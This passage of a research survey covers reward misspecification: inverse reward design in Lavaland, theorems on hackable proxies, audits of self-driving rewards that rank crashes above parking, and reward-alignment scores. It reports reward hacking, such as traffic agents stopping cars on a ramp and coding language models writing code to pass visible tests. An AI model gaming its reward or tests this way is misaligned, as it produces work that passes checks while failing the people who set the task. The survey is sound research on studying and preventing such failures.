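The calculation does give the agent some information about grass. On the training map, the agent can cross either four path cells or two grass cells. Set $\beta$ to 1, and suppose for simplicity that the designer could have written only two proxies, one for each route, and wrote the one that leads along the path. If the true value of grass is −3, the path route earns −4 and the grass route −6, so the probability of this choice is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, about 0.88. If the true value is −1, the grass route earns −2 and the probability drops to 0.12. An agent that began by considering both values equally likely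 now assigns a probability of about 0.88 to −3.

The same calculation doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the value of lava. Neither route contains lava, so the exponentials are the same for every lava value. If the agent considers 0, −1 and −100 equally likely before training, it still does afterwards, even though the designer's file contains a 0 for lava.

| Possible lava value | Probability | Return of six path cells | Return of two lava cells |
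|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | −6 | 0 |
| −1 | 1/3 | −6 | −2 |
| −100 | 1/3 | −6 | −200 |

The third step is *risk-averse planning*, in which the agent judges each route by its worst return under any of the candidates. The path scores −6 and the lava −200, so the robot takes the path.

In this example, averaging would have been enough to avoid the lava, since the lava route's average return is about −67. If the other two values stay equally likely, averaging favours the path when the probability of −100 is above 2.5 per cent. Planning for the worst case avoids the lava whenever that probability is above zero.

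Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to each other. Suppose the robot measures each route relative to the lava route. The lava route then scores 0 under all three candidates, and the path scores −6, −4 and +194. The path's worst score, −6, is below 0, so the robot would walk into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who discuss this problem in their appendix, tried three reference points that are more sensible, including the robot's starting position, and found that the choice made a substantial difference.

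### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed on every training cell, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. An agent that takes its reward literally, as the CoastRunners agent did, can go to the lava as if it were the target. An agent using inverse reward design takes into account that the designer could just as well have based the reward on the other sensor, so it heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

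In the harder versions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain indicators, and the numbers' typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, but none of lava. Inverse reward design still kept the robot out of lava more often than taking the reward literally did. All methods did worse when the program first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, because it sometimes labelled lava as target.

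### Whether the agent can be unsure about the right thing

The robot in the example avoids lava because someone gave its program a term for lava and a list of possible values that included −100. Someone therefore had to anticipate both lava and how bad it might be, although the example treats lava as unforeseen. If the list had contained only 0 and −1, the worst return of the lava route would have been −2, and the robot would have crossed.

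The harder Lavaland versions partly answer this objection, since nobody told the robot that lava existed. But a weighted sum of the 50 numbers could still distinguish lava from the other terrains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work if no candidate reward comes close to the true one, for example if the robot sees terrain only as colours.

Suppose the robot has a simpler sensor that measures only brightness, and path reads 0.8, grass 0.2 and lava 0.5. A reward that is linear in brightness and gives −1 for path and −3 for grass must give −2 for lava. The robot calculates a total of −4 for the lava route and crosses it, with no uncertainty about lava's reward.

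The method also assumes that we know which environments the designer had in mind and that the proxy works well in them. The Hungry Thirsty study partly supports the second assumption, since most of the rewards that failed did so only in the harder layout. If an agent had been given a list of the layouts a participant had tested, it would have had good reason to treat the reward as unreliable in the others. But the few rewards that failed even in the easier layout would have misled it.

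Finally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding when to ask the designer a question, and in the lava example one question would be enough.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

A designer with several training environments usually looks for one reward that works in all of them, and fixing it in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead. Their program treats each one as evidence about a common true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

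$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i)$$

A map with path and grass can then determine the value of grass, and one with path and lava can determine the value of lava.

Thirty people recruited online tried writing both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them in grid worlds. Another 60 did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. They set the rewards with sliders. The researchers then measured *regret*, the true return lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments new to the participants. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51 per cent less time and resulted in 70 per cent less regret. Participants also found it much easier. Part of the gain might have come from the statistical inference, so the researchers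 also applied it to the single rewards. This improved them, but the separate rewards still did better.

In further tests on grid worlds, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contained all five, the designer had to think about all of them at once anyway, and the advantage disappeared. The method saved time with five maps, but not clearly with three, seven or nine.

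Another of these tests directly supports the argument from indistinguishable rewards. Ratner and colleagues chose some maps on which many different rewards would produce the desired route, and others on which few would. People designed rewards faster for the first kind of map, but those rewards led to more regret on new maps. So a training environment may make reward design easy because it reveals little about what the designer wants.

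The researchers showed participants the route that the robot should take, an advantage that real designers lack. Separate rewards also don't help with terrain that appears on none of the maps. The search for new environments in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* is better suited to that problem.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might hope to avoid all this with a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

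$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is *unhackable* with respect to the true reward if an agent that improves its proxy return can never lower its true return. A proxy that assigns lava 0 when the true reward assigns it −100 is unhackable on the training maps but hackable on the new map.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. In this example, a proxy can safely leave out rooms as long as they matter no more in total than any single room it rewards.

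That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose instead that it cleans each room with probability 0.5, then raises the probability for the attic to 0.6 and lowers the probability for the kitchen to 0.3. The proxy return rises from 1.0 to 1.1, while the true return falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

The central theorem generalises this. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, at least two actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning roughly that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. Under these assumptions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank all the policies in the set identically. Such a proxy can therefore simplify the true reward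 only in ways that leave this ranking unchanged.

The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each reward function thus defines a direction in the space of visit counts $F^\pi$ in which the return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, an agent that can move freely in this space can always take a small step that raises one return and lowers the other, as the cleaning robot did.

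Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because they also contain an open set. Unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward exist for finite sets of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The same paper derives the central theorem from a more general theory that also covers agents trained in an inaccurate simulation. For these agents, a policy can look better in the simulation but be worse in reality, and restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative.

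The theorem is weaker evidence about practice than it seems, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. The difference can be tiny, or the worse policy can be one that no learning algorithm would ever find. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

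### More capable agents in the same environment

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the best-known early experiments for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They kept each environment the same and made the agent more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin. Each agent trained on a proxy, and the researchers also measured its return under what they defined as the true reward.

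| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | True return as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No harm |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No harm |
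| Epidemic | No political cost of restrictions | Fell suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No harm |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No harm |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Fell gradually |

In the best-known case, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. As a hypothetical example, if 20 cars merge and drive at 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If one car waits on the ramp while the other 19 drive at 20, the average rises to 19, even though the person in the waiting car never reaches their destination.

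Like a robot on a map without lava, a small network can't find the behaviour on which the proxy and the true reward disagree, so the proxy looks fine. A reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another for the same reason.

Comparing the two rewards on the agent's ordinary behaviour would not have given much warning either, because they were positively correlated in most of the environments, including some where hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues also tested whether simple detectors could spot the bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

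The table's four harmless cases need some qualification. When the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer instead of enlarging its network, the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement eventually lowered the true return. Some agents with the shooting penalty found a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level, where it survives without shooting. The researchers also wrote every proxy to be wrong, so the five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often ordinary designers' rewards fail.

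Some of the failures also depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the epidemic, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular, but a public health official might well prefer that policy. For the diabetes patient, they took cost as the true objective and health as the proxy because they had in mind a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Later studies of the same simulator do the reverse.

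### What later work changed

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the strict definition of hackability in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward over a familiar range of behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. They call the policy that produces this behaviour the *base policy*. Under their definition, a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves.

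This suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for straying into situations where the base policy seldom goes:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and $\mu$ is the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. The divergence $\chi^2$ grows quickly when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does. Spending 10 per cent of its time in a combination where the base policy spends 0.1 per cent adds about 10 to the divergence, and visiting one that the base policy never visits makes it infinite. $\lambda$ can be smaller when the proxy correlates better with the true reward.

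The usual penalty in training language models compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the situations the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues compared both penalties on three of the environments from 2022. The table shows true returns, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
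| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy in all three environments, which confirms the earlier finding. Penalising unusual actions did not help the diabetes patient, because giving slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal but gradually pushes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations prevented this, but in the epidemic it recovered only about a tenth of the difference between the base policy and training on the true reward. These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report results for the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't measure the true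 return would have to guess.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct the proxy instead. A judge compares what the agent does under the current proxy with what a reference policy does, and picks the better one. Their program then learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward of steps the proxy overvalues. In the same three environments and a small grid world, this method matched or beat all the others they tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. They note that inverse reward design would not suit these cases, because it assumes the proxy already leads to nearly optimal behaviour.

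The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judges. And when the researchers trained a new agent for longer on the corrected diabetes reward, its true return eventually fell again. One would expect this if the correction covers only the behaviour the judge saw.

Recent results from language models that write code, with automatic tests as the reward, only partly support the idea that more capable agents hack more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold like the one in the traffic simulator. Hacking became visible only above a certain model size, and a 14-billion-parameter model hacked more than a 7-billion-parameter one. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though none closed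 it completely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the kind of training seemed to matter more. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes much more often than models also trained broadly for safety and helpfulness, which almost never did.

These findings are compatible because the intended behaviour can earn the highest proxy reward in one environment but not in the other. On the highway, the agent gets a higher average speed by stopping the car than it could by merging, however skilfully. In coding, a correct program usually passes the visible tests just as well as one written only to pass them. A stronger model can therefore earn full marks by solving the task, while a weaker one may be able to earn them only by writing code to fit the tests.

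## Driving rewards compared with human judgement

Designers can catch some faults in a reward without training an agent. They pick two behaviours that everybody would rank the same way, add up the rewards for each by hand, and check whether the better one gets the higher return.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Brad Knox and four colleagues compared published rewards for self-driving cars with human judgement. Their comparison is still the most detailed of its kind. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. Driving suits this kind of test because nearly everyone agrees that a car shouldn't crash, even if they disagree about many other things it should do.

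The team used eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no argument that it is harmless |
| 2. Preference orderings | Two drives that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way |
| 3. Indifference points | A reward that makes driving worthwhile at a risk people wouldn't accept |
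| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that trained agents keep showing because it raises their return |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something people care about that has no effect on the reward, such as the passengers' comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same damage, such as one for collisions and one for repair costs |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward made to help one algorithm learn |
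| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the rules for ending an episode |

### Rewarding a way of driving

Knox's rule for the first check is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The team found that 13 of the 19 papers broke it, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or keeping the steering straight, or penalized it for changing lanes. Good drivers usually do most of what these functions encourage, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

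Some shaping is provably harmless. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that designers can add an extra reward of the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Here $\Phi$ is any score for how promising a situation looks, $s$ is the situation before the step and $s'$ the one after it. Over an endless drive, all these extra rewards cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the car started. A car that moves to the centre of its lane gets a bonus and pays it back when it leaves, so it can't profit from hugging the centre.

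Eight of the ten closely studied papers shaped their rewards, but none of the eight used such a method or separated the extra reward from the rest. Only two mentioned the shaping. One of these, on a racing game, also described the drawback that its cars always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so didn't take the best line.

### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, the team compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. In the tenth paper's task, a collision seems to be impossible. Most of the city tasks in the table run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

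| What the reward was written for | Crash halfway | Parked | Complete trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving around a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, in the paper that introduced CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, combined with imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, trained end to end | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
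| City driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| A racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. (For driving through a crowd, the audit prints −516 for the crash, but that leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Its own later calculation requires about −2,342.)

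The returns depend on assumptions about speed and the length of the route, but for most rows no reasonable change to them would reverse the order. The reward from the CARLA paper gives 1 for every metre of progress, and subtracts 0.00002 for wrecking the car and 2 for swerving fully out of the lane. A drive that ends in a crash would score worse than staying parked only if the crash happened within about two metres of the start.

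In all nine cases, a complete trip earns more than a crash, because a crash ends the episode and the car loses what it could have earned on the second half of the route. An agent that can drive safely therefore has good reason to do so, and the table doesn't mean that trained cars will crash on purpose. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't drive safely. In thick fog, for example, a sensible person may leave the car at home, but under these seven rewards the car should set off anyway.

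The team summed the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used a discount factor in training. Discounting would usually make the problem worse. With ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only about 5 per cent of its full penalty, while the car collects its reward for progress before the crash.

The racing game fits this comparison poorly because nobody gets hurt in it, and the audit marks it as an exception. Without it, six of eight rewards fail.

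### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward that ranks a certain crash below parking can still make a very risky drive worthwhile. The third check measures this. If the return for parking lies between the returns for a crash and for a complete trip, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and parking are worth the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

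This $p$ is the *indifference point*. At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash and also drives half a trip before crashing, so the distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, each kilometre earns +1 and a crash earns −10. A complete trip is worth 10, a crash at the halfway point is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and parking is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking have the same expected reward when $0 = 10p - 5(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/3$. The car then completes one trip for every two crashes, covering 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 10 km therefore scores the same on average as one that stays parked.

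If the penalty is 4 instead, a crash at the halfway point is worth 5 − 4 = +1, which is better than staying parked. There is no longer an indifference point, because driving is worthwhile even if every trip ends in a crash.

If a car receives a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of $C$ per crash, driving is worthwhile unless the car crashes more than once every $C$ kilometres.

Only two of the nine published rewards have an indifference point. For the intersection reward, $p$ is 0.83, so about one crossing in six can end in a crash, or roughly one crash per 0.1 km. For the crowd reward, $p$ is 0.96, so about one 40-metre trip in 26 can end in a crash, or roughly one crash per 1 km.

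For comparison, the team estimated how often a drunk teenager crashes. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at an illegal blood alcohol level. All nine rewards allow more crashes per kilometre than this, and the strictest, for driving through a crowd, allows about 2,000 times as many. By these figures, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km, so a reward of +1 per kilometre would need a crash penalty of about 2,000 to match that rate and about 75,000 to match a sober teenager's.

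The human figures are rough, and police reports leave out small bumps that a simulator would count, but neither is likely to explain a factor of 2,000. Converting the results to kilometres is more questionable, because both rewards cover short, difficult manoeuvres that make up only part of a normal drive. But even without the conversion, a crash in one crossing out of six is clearly too many.

The result for the crowd also depends on the time limit. The crowd's reward consists entirely of penalties, and the parked car gets −120 only because it loses 0.1 at every step for two minutes. If parking carried no penalty, even a perfect trip, at −31, would score worse than not driving.

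### Choosing the penalty

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, which is that a car just learning to drive crashes constantly. If the penalty is very large, staying still earns more reward than driving badly, so the algorithm learns to stop moving and never gets the practice it needs. At +1 per kilometre, a beginner that crashes every 5 km averages −399 per kilometre with a penalty of 2,000, but +0.2 with a penalty of 4.

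*DriveMind* (2025) offers some support for this. Agents that got −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise ended up almost motionless, but that reward gives no credit for progress, so standing still is the best policy. A more relevant result is that a reward that also encouraged smooth forward driving, but gave collisions the heaviest weight, often led to overly cautious driving.

Knox's team reply that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives, but the risk that people accept does not. The true reward should therefore contain the realistic penalty from the start. The designer can treat a weaker penalty as temporary shaping and raise it as the car improves, from 4 to 2,000 in the example. When the car crashes only once every 5,000 km, it still gains an average of 0.6 per kilometre under the full penalty. The designer could also start with a policy that can already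 drive. Both ideas seem sound, but the team did not test them.

A large penalty in the code may also have less effect than it appears to. Knox gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the learning algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and +1, as the Atari agents' algorithm did, a crash and a successful arrival become equally important.

The audit suggests estimating the true penalty by expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, a car that kills someone every 11.6 million kilometres just breaks even.

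Even progress is hard to reward well. Most of these reward functions give equal credit for every metre. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would get the same progress reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and his colleagues say they would much prefer the service that cancels.

### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer papers, but its tests are easy to apply to a few recent rewards.

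Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, removed most of the shaping. Their reward is the percentage of the route that the car completes, reduced while the car is breaking a lesser rule such as the speed limit. A crash ends the episode and carries a penalty of 1. They explicitly make the designers' argument that the penalty has to be small enough that, early in training, the agent isn't worse off for starting to drive.

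An older reward, called Roach, has a loophole. It rewards the car for matching a target speed, which is 0 at a red light, so a waiting car collects reward for doing nothing. CARLA's lights stay red much longer than green, and some agents learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red.

Results with the simpler reward also contradict the claim that a car can't learn without shaping, at least in this simulator. When the algorithm learned from 256 samples at a time, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 and the simple reward to 21. With 1,024 samples at a time, Roach's reward led to a score of 2 and the simple reward to 38, and with much more training the simple reward reached 64. So which reward worked better depended on a training setting, as in Hungry Thirsty.

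*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. The episode continues after a crash, so a car can hit another, continue to the goal and still end with a positive total reward. This matters less for agents that only drive in a simulator.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, want to put their policy in a real car in the Estonian city of Tartu. An agent earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and loses $C(1 + 0.1v)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. During training, each agent gets a random $C$ between 0 and 1, so that careful drivers share the road with reckless ones. An agent with a low $C$ fails the crash test by design. For evaluation, the researchers set $C$ to 1.

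*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving and penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

The table leaves out smaller terms for speed, progress and comfort. The last column gives the crash rate per trip above which parking is a better choice than driving.

| Reward | Complete trip | Trip with a crash | Parked | Crashes allowed |
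|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, crash halfway | 100 | 49 | 0 | All trips |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, car still arrives | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | All trips |
| The same, car never arrives | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 4 in 7 |
| Sisask and colleagues, $C = 1$, crash halfway at 10 m/s | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 in 3 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hits a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0 | 5 in 7 |
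| The same, hits a pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 0 | 5 in 8 |

None of these rewards is as strict as the two older ones that passed the second check. But this is only a handful of papers, and a system can limit risk by means other than its reward. As its title suggests, the ethics-aware system controls the risk of rare accidents separately, so it is probably less reckless than its reward alone would indicate.

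*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and replaces the whole return for a stretch with −5 if it contains a crash. Progress in earlier stretches can still offset the crash, but progress in the same stretch can't. If the progress term can reach 1 per step, a perfect stretch earns about 27.5, enough to offset five crashes.

Reward shaping is also still common. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) penalizes straying from a reference path, pointing in the wrong direction and missing a target speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many similar terms, including a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

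Sisask and colleagues also found a loophole in their own reward. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and penalizes cars for crossing the line while it is red. Some cars learned to go around the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines running a red light differently from the training simulator.

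The same policy often failed to stop at stop signs, because the researchers' map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs and the reward doesn't penalize running either. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, the car had nobody to yield to. In 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Benchmark scores can have the same faults as rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) scores policies in its own simulator by taking the share of routes completed and subtracting the rates of collisions and of leaving the road, with a minimum of 0. A car that completes 51 per cent of its trips and crashes on the other 49 per cent therefore scores higher than one that never moves. On the hardest level of another benchmark, a policy trained to imitate human drivers scored 32.5, and a more cautious one trained in simulation scored 21.6. The imitator tended to drive fast, which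 helped it outrun cars that were trying to cause a collision. Across the whole benchmark, it crashed at an average speed of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the cautious policy.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

The crash test gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended it to a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks several pieces of behaviour, and a program ranks the same ones by their return. The score is

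$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The score is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, so it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Harmless shaping of the kind Ng described doesn't change it either, provided the behaviours start from the same situations.

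Suppose a safe trip is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. Most people would rather stay parked. They agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Lowering the reward for a crash to −100 makes the gamble worth −1 and raises the score to a perfect 1. But driving would still earn more than parking as long as fewer than one trip in 11 ended in a crash. The score covers only the behaviour that somebody thought of ranking. It also counts every pair equally, though ranking a crash correctly matters much more than putting two ordinary trips in the right order.

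The researchers tested whether the score helps designers by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, after looking at an expert's ranking of 12 pieces of behaviour. With only the reward functions and this ranking, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. Seeing the score as well raised this to 93 per cent, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95 per cent. They also found the choice less demanding with this extra information.

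The "expert" was the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the score gave participants a strong hint about the answer. A real expert would be less consistent, and the study didn't count the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. Eleven practitioners had to choose eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game where a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips. Every participant saw 15 of these pairs and the returns their current weights gave each clip, but only six participants also saw the score.

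Agents trained with these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five (p = 0.042). The group with the score also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. However, the standard error for the group without it was 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more working reward in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably. Even with the score, people's rewards did worse on average than the game's default reward, which succeeded every time.

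Participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, even with the score. The researchers therefore also trained reward functions to maximise a smooth version of it. They replaced the yes-or-no agreement on each pair with

$$y \tanh\bigl(\alpha(G_1 - G_2)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first behaviour and −1 otherwise, $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the result responds to a difference between them. The usual training formula puts a lot of weight on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. This one largely ignores them, which helps if the person made a mistake but could also hide a serious disagreement.

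In Lunar Lander, agents using the learned rewards succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the usual formula, a difference that could easily be chance. On the Hopper, they averaged a return of 1,011, roughly what a robot gets for standing still and well below the 2,540 that agents reached with the true reward.

The method did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Starting from comparisons that favoured faster laps, it raised the weight on progress from 1 to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. The researchers then prepared two sets of comparisons, one favouring aggressive driving and one favouring timid driving. Given the aggressive set, the method reduced the penalty for collisions to almost nothing. Given the timid set, it raised that penalty from 0.5 to 2.4 and removed the reward for overtaking, and the resulting cars finished further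 back. Both rewards fit their own comparisons, so someone still has to decide whose comparisons to use.

### Goals instead of rewards

Non-experts might avoid these problems by stating a goal, such as "the passenger is at the station", instead of assigning numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether this is easier. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to fetch a passenger and charge its battery. They specified the behaviour in each video both by ticking the facts that should be true at the end and by filling in a table of rewards. Another 15 people chose which of three videos matched a given goal or reward.

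| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | 18% | 47% |
| Specify it, with videos that highlight facts becoming false | 73% | 67% |
| Specify it for the suitcase robot, with rewards for facts only | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 93% | 91% |

The researchers had expected goals to do better than rewards, but in the first version rewards did better. Many people had ticked facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts it down at the end. A goal that includes such a fact is impossible to reach, whereas a reward for holding the suitcase may do no harm. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, rewards no longer had an advantage, though only five people took part in that version.

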